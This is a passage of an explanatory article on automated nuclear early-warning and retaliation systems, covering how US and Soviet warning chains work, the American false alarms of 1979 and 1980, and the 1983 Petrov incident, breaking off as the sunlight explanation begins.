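# Automated nuclear early warning and retaliation systems, and whether so narrow a machine could end civilization

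## How nuclear warning and retaliation systems work

A nuclear early warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects a missile attack before the missiles land. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such networks from about 1960. Warning gives a government time to protect its leaders, send its bombers into the air, or fire its own missiles before the attack destroys them. A retaliation system consists of the codes, radio links and launch crews that carry out a leader's order to launch missiles. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems on the American side alone.

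The American government has published reports and handbooks about its warning and retaliation system. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet system comes from former officials and the researchers who talked to them, so the American system is easier to follow from start to finish.

### From rocket plume to launch order

Suppose Russia fires intercontinental ballistic missiles at the United States. American satellites with infrared sensors detect the large plume of heat from the rocket engines almost at once, as Knight-Boyle describes in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists. The system compares the infrared signature with those of earlier launches. Ground stations process the data and send the result to three headquarters: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado;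 Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

The next sensors are radars at five large sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which send out radio pulses and track whatever reflects them. Their range is about 3,000 miles, so they detect a missile from Russia roughly ten minutes after its launch. Computers use the track to estimate where the missile came from and where it will land. Before the satellites existed, radar was the only warning system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and the infrared satellites that followed extended this to 25 or 30.

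Officers then have to agree on what the screens mean. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe three levels of emergency call in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the command posts compare their data. If the commander of NORAD sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and can order the first protective steps. The third level, the missile attack conference, includes the president. Nobody had ever convened one at the time of the report. Present procedure also starts with junior officers and moves up to senior ones, but Knight-Boyle writes that in a massive surprise attack the command posts would probably bring in the president immediately.

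Some protective steps can be taken without the president's order. In 1980, the commander of the bomber force could order crews to board their aircraft and start the engines at the first sign of attack. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent because a bomber on the ground has only minutes to escape, and a crew can shut its engines down again.

The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide, always nearby, carries a case with a list of prepared strike plans, and the president proves his identity by reading a code from a card. The command center at the Pentagon turns his order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it can take as little as a minute. Launch crews compare the codes with those in their safes. Five crews of two officers each share control of a squadron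 of 50 land-based missiles. Any two crews can launch the squadron by turning their keys together, so the launch could go ahead even if the other three refused. Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about 15 minutes to launch theirs. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

Detection, analysis, conferences, briefing, decision and launch all have to fit into the flight time of the attacking missiles. The Congressional Research Service puts that time at about 30 minutes for a missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine close to the American coast. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy group, subtracts launch time, which it puts at 2 minutes for missiles in silos and 12 for those on submarines. From a 30-minute flight, that leaves at most 28 minutes for the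 steps before a silo launch and 18 for those before a submarine launch. If the attacking missile lands in 15 minutes, the same subtraction leaves 13 minutes before a silo launch.

Estimates differ on how much of this time remains for the president. Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service both report expert estimates of less than ten minutes. In 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, put it at three to seven minutes. NTI puts it at two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because they rest on different assumptions about how long it takes to confirm that the attack is real. All of them come from reasoning about procedure, not from timing anyone in a real attack.

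### Missed attacks, false alarms and the second sensor

A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. It can be caused by a natural signal, a harmless launch or an equipment fault. Infrared sensors are prone to mistaking natural signals for missiles, because other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a rocket's. Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match before the system reports a launch, but the system may then miss a real missile.

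Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes a 2011 internal instruction in which Strategic Command acknowledges this trade-off. The instruction divides warning into detection (picking an event out of background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (deciding whether the event threatens anyone) and notification (telling the command posts). Better performance in each role brings more false reports. Strategic Command concedes that this relationship can be adjusted, "but the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

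The right balance between speed and avoiding false reports depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, American commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, since a soldier who takes shelter needlessly loses little. For an attack on the United States itself, the instruction requires timely and unambiguous warning. Hayes doubts that any real system can provide this, because the information it receives is normally degraded. He also notes that the regional and national warning systems share satellites and ground stations. In the regional system, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis.

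The main defense against error at the national level is dual phenomenology, the rule that an attack must show up on two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. In practice, these are infrared satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect solid objects. Sunlight can fool an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. Birds or orbiting debris may return an echo, but they have no rocket plume for a satellite to detect.

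A second sensor makes a warning much more credible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the satellites never miss an attack but raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand. When they report an attack, the odds are about a thousand to one that the report is false. Now add radars that are equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the satellites' errors. Both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, on average. Because real attacks are just as rare, even a joint report is only as likely to be true as false. This improvement depends entirely on the errors being independent, and a single fault that made both sensors report falsely at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, would undo it.

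Dual phenomenology has two further limits. First, it guards against misreading by a sensor, but not against faults in the equipment that carries the results to the command posts, as happened in the American alarms of June 1980. Second, radar cannot confirm a missile from Russia until about a third of its flight is over, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrive.

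In 1972, Soviet planners wanted an early-warning network of satellites and radars that worked on different physical principles, Podvig recounts in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), but the network never covered all possible launch areas. In practice, it was meant to detect a massive attack and could miss single launches. Podvig adds that when time is very short, the procedures for assessing a warning and deciding on a response "have to be almost automatic", even if people carry them out.

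### When to fire

A state can plan to respond to a nuclear attack at one of three moments, and the danger of a false alarm depends mostly on which one it chooses.

| Posture | What comes before the launch | What a false alarm can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensors report an attack, but no enemy warhead has exploded | A nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked |
| Launch under attack | The first warheads have exploded and others are still coming | Higher readiness, but no launch, because no explosions follow |
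| Retaliation after impact | The attack is over, and the state fires what has survived | Higher readiness, but no launch |

Sources use the terms for launch timing inconsistently. Some American sources, including NTI, use "launch under attack" for firing before the enemy missiles arrive, which is launch on warning. A Soviet phrase that Western writers often translate as "launch on warning" meant a launch after some warheads had already reached their targets, according to two handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov published on the research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). Khromov had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s.

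By his account, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. When sensors indicated an attack, the leadership could issue a preliminary command that raised the forces' readiness and made a launch physically possible. The missiles would be launched only if further conditions were met, and one of these appears to have been nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The site concludes that the 1983 Soviet alarm was less dangerous than most people believe, because nobody would have fired based on sensor data alone.

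This testimony is important, but it comes from one well-placed man and describes a policy, which leaves open what a frightened leadership would have done. A false alarm could also have had some effect under the Soviet procedure, because a preliminary command removed one of the barriers to launch. Outsiders do not really know present Russian practice, according to the site. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes a procedure in which the Russian leadership waits for radar data and may then order a launch on warning, before any warhead has landed.

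The United States keeps the option of launching on warning but does not require the president to use it. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that the option requires early detection of the attack, a quick decision by the president and rapid launch by the commanders. Its supporters argue that it strengthens deterrence because an enemy could not expect to destroy the American missiles in their silos. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also argue that a president can always wait for better information and that his advisers would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Bombers can take off early, and submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate later.

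Critics reply that the option to wait may be worth little when a warning arrives. Silos are fixed targets, so a president who hesitates may lose the missiles in them. Blair, a Princeton researcher who spent much of his career on nuclear command, wrote elsewhere that a president could become "hostage to the protocol itself" and order retaliation for an attack that had never happened. Congress was concerned enough to require a study of how to give the president more time, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out. The supporters' point about ambiguous signals is convincing when political tensions are low, but much less so during a war between nuclear powers.

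### What a machine can take over

A state could, in principle, automate four steps in nuclear retaliation: detecting missile exhaust plumes, judging whether they indicate an attack, deciding whether to retaliate, and transmitting the launch order.

Machines already do the detecting, since no person could watch the whole surface of the Earth for heat. People and machines share the work of judging whether an attack is under way. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, describes automated displays that officers check by voice with the sensor sites, followed by an assessment that combines sensor data with the judgment of the commander of NORAD. The president then decides how to respond. If the president orders a launch, officers at the command center compose the message, computers and radio links transmit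 it, and crews turn the keys. The Soviet Union automated more of this process with Perimeter, a partly automatic system for sending launch orders after a decapitating strike, an attack intended to kill the leaders or cut their communications.

Hart and Goldwater recommended that one commander determine whether the country was under attack and a different commander manage the response. They found no one in the Defense Department who disagreed. They also insisted that people evaluated the data at every step and that only people could order action on a warning.

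Such a system has a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot take the critical step without a person's decision. The term refers to the person's authority, not how much the person knows. A president has full authority to decide whether to launch, but everything he knows about the attack comes through sensors and computers, and he has a few minutes to question that information.

A narrow system performs one task or a small set of related tasks. Examples include software that sorts heat signatures into missiles and other things, and a transmitter that repeats a launch order. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person's decision at each step. Narrowness and autonomy vary separately. The sorting software would be equally narrow whether it sent its results to an officer or directly to the missiles. An actuator is the part through which a system acts on the world,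 such as the boiler a thermostat controls or, here, the nuclear forces. In the American arrangement, people stand between the warning computers and the nuclear forces, so a computer's warning can lead to a launch only if someone decides to act on it.

### The question and the evidence

The end of civilization here means the collapse of states, trade and food supply over most of the world, short of human extinction. For a warning system to cause this, it would have to give a false alarm, people or an automatic system would have to act on the alarm, and the resulting war would have to be large enough.

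No nuclear war has ever started from a false alarm, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting cases. We would expect a long run of safe outcomes from a well-guarded system, but a dangerous system might also produce one by luck. The evidence has to come from examining each step of warning and retaliation separately. Official records show that false alarms occur and how American officers handled some of them, although secrecy has left gaps. Far fewer Soviet documents are open, so historians of the Soviet side depend on the testimony of participants, who are recalling events from decades ago and may each have known only part of the system.

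Theories of accidents suggest why safeguards fail together, and theories of deterrence suggest why a government might want to automate retaliation. Probability models use known incidents to estimate how often a war might result, but modelers have to assume the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch, because this has never happened. Laboratory experiments can test how readily people accept a machine's advice, though without the stakes of a real nuclear decision. Researchers use simulations to estimate what a nuclear war would do to the climate and harvests. Government documents set out which of the four functions a state promises to leave to people, but outsiders can seldom inspect the machines to check.

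## Official records of American false alarms, 1960 to 1980

American records of false missile warnings go back to October 1960, when a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system produced a false report of a missile attack. Officers soon realized the mistake, according to a secret history of the warning system, parts of which the National Security Archive has published. The moon reflects radar pulses much as a missile does, and no warning satellites were yet in service to check the radar against.

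The records for most of the next two decades are thin. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 remained almost unknown for many years, and the Archive could not say whether other serious incidents followed. The record is much fuller for 1979 and 1980, because the press learned of several alarms, and the Senate, Congress's auditors and the Pentagon all investigated.

### How often officers met to discuss an attack

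Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences, the lowest of three levels of emergency call, at the command posts between January 1979 and June 1980. The posts held these when a sensor had picked up a physical event that was not a threatening launch, or when operators had changed a sensor's position or settings in a way that might produce odd readings. They held another 147 display conferences, about two a week, on detected events that might have threatened North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, but no missile attack conference, the level that includes the president.

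| Threat assessment conference | What the system indicated | Cause given by the Senate report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One missile from a submarine, due to land off Oregon | A radar tracked a rocket body falling out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Test data entered the live computer system |
| 15 March 1980 | A missile that might reach North America | A Soviet training launch with an unusual track |
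| 3 June 1980 | Missile numbers that kept changing | A chip failed in a communications device |

The General Accounting Office, which audited government programs for Congress, listed five threat assessment conferences in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The list includes the alarm of 6 June 1980, apparently by mistake. A White House note written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained the alarm below that level. William Odom, who wrote the note, was Brzezinski's military assistant and joined threat assessment conferences from the White House.

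The senators' count also begins too late to show how common threat assessment calls were. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes the third such call of 1978, held on 21 June. It lasted seven minutes, and NORAD ended it after finding a computer mistake at one of its radars.

The counts are least reliable for faults inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD officials told the senators that such faults might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980. Bomber crews also reacted to events other than the four alarms in the table. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that a few Soviet test launches had looked threatening for long enough that the Air Force alerted crews or had them start their engines.

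Odom's notes on two of the conferences show how officers decided with incomplete data. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center connected him to a call about a missile that one of three West Coast radars had apparently detected. The radar operators had high confidence in the track, which ended about 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have started a different emergency call, which would have included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The duty officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. He added that he could have put the president on the line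 instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

The cause of that alarm is less certain than it appears in the Senate report. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet space object seem less likely, and that the radar's software should have been able to recognize one. He thought the cause might never become clear. A year later, the senators gave the falling rocket body as the cause without expressing doubt. Investigators may have learned more in the meantime, but the senators did not explain in their report what had changed.

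The March 1980 alarm began when Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and the range of possible landing points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the conference ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, had changed its readiness, and the plane from which a president could direct a nuclear war had begun to roll. Odom thought convening the conference had been prudent. No sensor or computer had failed, but for a short time the harmless launch looked the same as a dangerous one.

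### The test data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens in NORAD's command post, under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same information appeared at Strategic Air Command's headquarters and the Pentagon. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

The most detailed public official account is a memo from Brown to Carter. Odom (1979) forwarded it in *NORAD False Alarm*, commenting that the president should see it "if only for the record". Brown explained that the NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, so they began the procedures for an incoming mass raid. A senior officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

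Officers could tell the alarm was false because the sensors also sent data to the command posts by routes that bypassed the faulty display. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies that a real attack could not have produced. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the infrared satellites, which were working normally, had detected no launches, and the radars that should have been tracking the missiles had found none. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm and therefore saw no need for a missile attack conference.

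The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly different timeline, in which test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. The two timelines may begin at different moments or end at different decisions.

Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president or the secretary of defense on board. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) instructed American diplomats to tell NATO allies that the fighters had launched because of an earlier alert. There had been no earlier alert, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose correction the National Security Archive reports.

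Accounts disagree about what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) also writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote his memo less than two weeks after the event and had access to the commanders, so his account would normally deserve more trust. But Hart and Goldwater found that, until the middle of 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force upon any indication of a missile attack. If those instructions already applied in November, either the duty officer did not follow them or Brown left something out. NORAD's own report on the incident might settle the question, but it was still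 secret in 2012, when the Archive described a pending request for its release.

### Why "the wrong tape" is the wrong explanation

Pentagon officials told reporters that someone at NORAD had mistakenly loaded a training tape into the live warning system. Many later accounts repeat some version of this story. UPI (2019), for example, described the incident as a missile launch drill that NORAD's systems registered as a real attack.

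The documents describe a test of 427M, a new computer system that NORAD was introducing. Staff were testing it with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and some of the simulated data reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. In a March 1980 letter, summarized by the National Security Archive, he wrote that he did not know whether human error, computer error or both had caused it.

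The documents suggest that the false alarm resulted from a decision to test software on the same system that was watching for an attack, rather than from one careless person loading the wrong tape. Better training might have been enough to prevent a repeat of that kind of mistake. NORAD had recognized the danger of testing on the live system before the alarm and asked for a separate test computer, but its request was turned down for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government built a separate test facility in Colorado Springs at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO.

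### Brezhnev's protest

The Soviet leadership learned of the alarm from the American press, if not earlier from its own intelligence. A few days later the Soviet ambassador delivered a message to Carter from the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev. In *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, Brezhnev (1979) called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such incidents. He was also disturbed by press reports that neither Carter nor the secretary of defense knew of the warning while it was happening.

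American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's protest was sincere. NATO was due to decide in December whether to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Odom dismissed the protest in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* as the start of a propaganda campaign against that decision. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviet Union for worrying. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

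The United States took the harder line, replying on 4 December that the Soviet message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. Soviet diplomats answered that their government had acted out of natural concern and had not wanted a quarrel. The Soviet government may have been both frightened by the incident and willing to exploit it. The exchange shows that an American false alarm had effects outside the American warning system, but nothing in it suggests that Soviet forces changed their readiness.

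### Did Brzezinski get a call at three in the morning?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff under Carter and later became secretary of defense. Gates heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski waited for confirmation and asked Odom to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom then called again and said there were 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he assumed that everyone would be dead within half an hour.

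The National Security Archive connected this story to 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. But the story is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. According to Brown, officers at the main command posts noticed serious discrepancies within about a minute and ended the matter in less than six minutes, which leaves very little time for three telephone calls with pauses between them. Neither Brown's memo nor the notes that Odom and Brzezinski attached to it mention such a call.

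Several details fit 3 June 1980 better, and Kimball gives that date. The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and Strategic Air Command certainly prepared its bombers that night. The failed device was replacing zeros with 2s, which could easily produce the number 2,200, although not 250. Odom monitored the conference call during the alarm and called it "eerie". The previous October, he had received the four o'clock call about a supposed missile off Oregon, which left only a few minutes to act.

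Perhaps Brzezinski or Gates combined memories of more than one night. The story may still be true in outline, but because it is a secondhand recollection published about 16 years after the events, it is weak evidence that the United States came within a minute of waking the president on 9 November 1979.

### The chip that printed 2s in June 1980

NORAD's computers sent a constant stream of messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, but with zeros for the number of missiles launched from land and from submarines. As long as the zeros kept arriving, officers at the other end knew that the line was open and that NORAD was reporting no attack.

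Before leaving NORAD, each message passed through a multiplexer, a small computer that put the results of the analysis into the form needed for transmission. One of its integrated circuits failed and began replacing some zeros with 2s at random, so a field that should have contained 000 could contain 002 or 200. Because the line check had the same format as an attack report, changing one digit was enough to turn it into a warning of 200 missiles. With a different format, the same fault would probably have produced a damaged test message.

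NORAD could not see the error because its own screens received their data by another route and it had no display of what it was sending to others. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, traces the problem to 28 May, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody took protective action, but NORAD began to investigate.

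The fault returned early on 3 June. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later the number rose, quickly reaching 200. The staff called NORAD, where officers had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes of the first indication, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their planes. About six minutes after the alarm began, the display showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the northern radars. Six minutes later, false numbers appeared at the Pentagon, where a display at one point showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

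By then every command post believed that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues depended on the fault being random. In November the test data had simulated a complete attack and had appeared on several sets of screens at once, so officers had to rely more heavily on the sensors.

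According to the senators, the Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also required commanders to protect their headquarters. An airborne command post in the Pacific therefore took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's emergency command plane taxied into position but did not take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

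NORAD's engineers added a program to catch the error and ran the system in the same configuration to find the source. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault appeared again, but the new program did not catch it. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and bomber crews started their engines for the second time that week. Officers dismissed the warning sooner this time, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

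Brown explained to Carter why the bomber crews had reacted so quickly. In the 1950s and 1960s, Strategic Air Command had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 it kept them on the ground, so it had to raise their readiness at any sign of an attack, even one that might later seem unlikely.

### What NORAD redesigned

After the June alarms, NORAD stopped checking its lines with blank attack reports and used ordinary communications test messages instead, so a report containing missile numbers now set off an alert inside NORAD's own command post. A new display showed NORAD's officers what they were sending to the other command posts, and NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning. Programmers also added a standard error check, in which the sending computer calculates a short code from each message and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If a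 digit has changed on the way, the two results will almost certainly differ.

The military also began requiring Strategic Air Command's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The command posts kept a voice line open continuously so that officers could quickly identify a false display. In orders of 12 and 27 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders not to raise readiness or move forces on a computer warning unless direct sensor data confirmed it, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive.

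These changes made it less likely that a damaged message would again lead crews to start their bombers' engines, but a crew that waits for confirmation has less time to escape a real attack.

A 46-cent chip became the public explanation for the June alarms. It was the probable cause, and several laboratories and contractors examined it. But in July Brown reported to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. A chip failure would also account only for the wrong digits. They became an attack warning because of the message format and because outgoing messages were not adequately checked.

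### Was the system vindicated?

In November 1979, Odom drafted a covering note for Brzezinski to send to Carter, in which he summarized Brown as concluding that the system had been "vindicated". People and machines had made errors, but others had contained and corrected them. Brown himself wrote that the system's basic elements were sound. He also assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned.

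Within four months, test data twice entered the warning system as real data. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a new California radar site, not yet in service, treated a simulated missile as real. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch incorrectly after receiving an incorrect instruction. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the participants in the second test had 72 hours' notice and were connected by a voice line. They recognized the error at once, and no forces reacted. Brown's new precautions therefore seem to have limited the harm, but they did not prevent the errors. The separate test facility might not have prevented them either, since they began at a radar site and a satellite station.

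After the false alarms of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that they "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. He remained confident that people would prevent any irreversible action, but in July he warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

GAO judged the November and June failures preventable and attributed them to errors in operating procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings. It also found deeper problems in the 427M program. Eight contractors worked under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had required NORAD to use standard military computers that were not designed to process data in real time. The system's capacity was so limited that NORAD had to postpone 49 of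 its missile warning requirements. The program was five years late, and the Air Force's inspector general put the extra cost at $80 million to $100 million.

Hart and Goldwater partly blamed government purchasing rules, which treated a missile warning computer much like one for a payroll office. GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms. But it did not expect even a well-managed system to be free of error. It thought alarms like those of October and March could happen again, because designers could not anticipate every unusual object or missile track.

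The Senate report supports Brown on the role of people. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June, because trained officers had evaluated the false information correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. That conclusion is reasonable for June, but the word "vindicated" goes too far because it implies that the officers' success showed the whole system was sound. The officers had to correct failures that better design and management could have prevented, and the same computers were still in use during the next failure.

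### What secrecy and self-interest may hide

The official records are good evidence for what happened inside the warning system. Brown's memos, the Senate report, the GAO report and the Pacific Command history had different authors and purposes, but their accounts of the June alarms match on the main events. Many of the records were secret and written for people who needed accurate information to repair the system, and they are often franker than the public statements. In the same month that Brown privately called the situation very serious, he suggested telling the public that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

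Officials also had reasons to play down the alarms. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with as little publicity as possible. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) sent Carter a summary that the Pentagon had written for congressional leaders and pointed out that it could also serve as a press release if the incident leaked. After the June alarms, a White House adviser proposed a study of accidental nuclear war. In *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, Odom (1980) argued against it, partly because it might lead to "debates we cannot win" about the command system's weaknesses.

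Short internal summaries could make an alarm seem simpler than it had been. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes. Officers needed about that long to recognize the data as false, but the 3 June episode lasted more than half an hour. He also compared the computer to a burglar alarm, with no direct role in decisions to retaliate. The comparison is partly fair, but both alarms sent bomber crews to their planes.

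The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) describes a conference call in which the Pentagon told commanders how to respond to future warnings. A government panel declassified the memo in January 2025, but the passage on those instructions remains secret. The Pacific Command history describes at least part of the new procedures.

These records also cannot show how the same officers would have acted during a war scare. They judged each alarm when few of them had reason to expect an attack. Sagan has argued that political tension or a badly timed Soviet missile test could have made them more willing to believe the warning. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite mistake, mishandling a real attack. They noticed an "air of confusion" at the command posts on 3 June, after officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether those officers could have dealt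 with a real attack that began the same way.

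## Testimony and reconstruction of the Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles at the Soviet Union. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and years later newspapers in many countries called him the man who saved the world.

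Documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are "virtually nonexistent", as Podvig notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), so accounts of that night rest on interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories.

### The night at Serpukhov-15

Serpukhov-15 was a closed military site about 70 kilometers southwest of Moscow. Its only function was to control the Oko ("eye") satellites, which watched for launches from the American missile fields. The satellites sent their images straight to the ground, where computers searched them for the heat of a rocket engine. Operators could also look at a visual picture from the sensors, but an algorithm generated the alarm. Podvig writes that the designers took particular pride in having computers rather than people make the assessment.

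The system was new and had a poor record. The military had formally accepted it for service only in December 1982. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days, according to Podvig. Each satellite carried a self-destruct package that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites were destroyed this way before the designers removed the packages in 1983. By that September seven satellites were working, enough to watch the missile fields around the clock.

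Petrov knew these weaknesses better than most officers did. He was a software engineer who spent much of his time adjusting Oko's programs and regularly worked 12-hour shifts in the control room, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Chatham House, a British research institute, says he was covering for a sick colleague that night.

In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalled that a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". He sat still for a few seconds. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later the siren sounded for a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". All five missiles seemed to come from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he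 recalled that the crew were staring at him and were "close to panic".

The crew checked the equipment and software, found no fault, and looked for the launches in the visual picture. According to Podvig, the picture did not confirm them, but Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check. If Podvig is right, Petrov had some evidence against the alarm rather than merely a lack of evidence for it.

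Petrov gave several reasons for his judgment. His training had taught him to expect a massive American attack, and Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". All the reported launches came from one base. He thought a sudden attack was unlikely even with relations so bad, and he did not trust the new system. According to Chatham House, the top reliability rating made him suspicious, because the system should not have been able to produce it under those conditions. He also spoke of a gut feeling. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

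Petrov mentioned one more reason, that the Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. This cannot have been strong evidence at the time, because he had about ten minutes to decide and the radars would have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. A missile from Montana takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that the radars gave at most about 15 minutes of warning.

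### Sunlight on high clouds

The accepted explanation is that the satellite mistook reflected sunlight for rocket exhaust. Forden and colleagues used the satellite's orbit and the physics of infrared sensors to work out how this could have happened. They had no access to secret Soviet data and called their account a guess.

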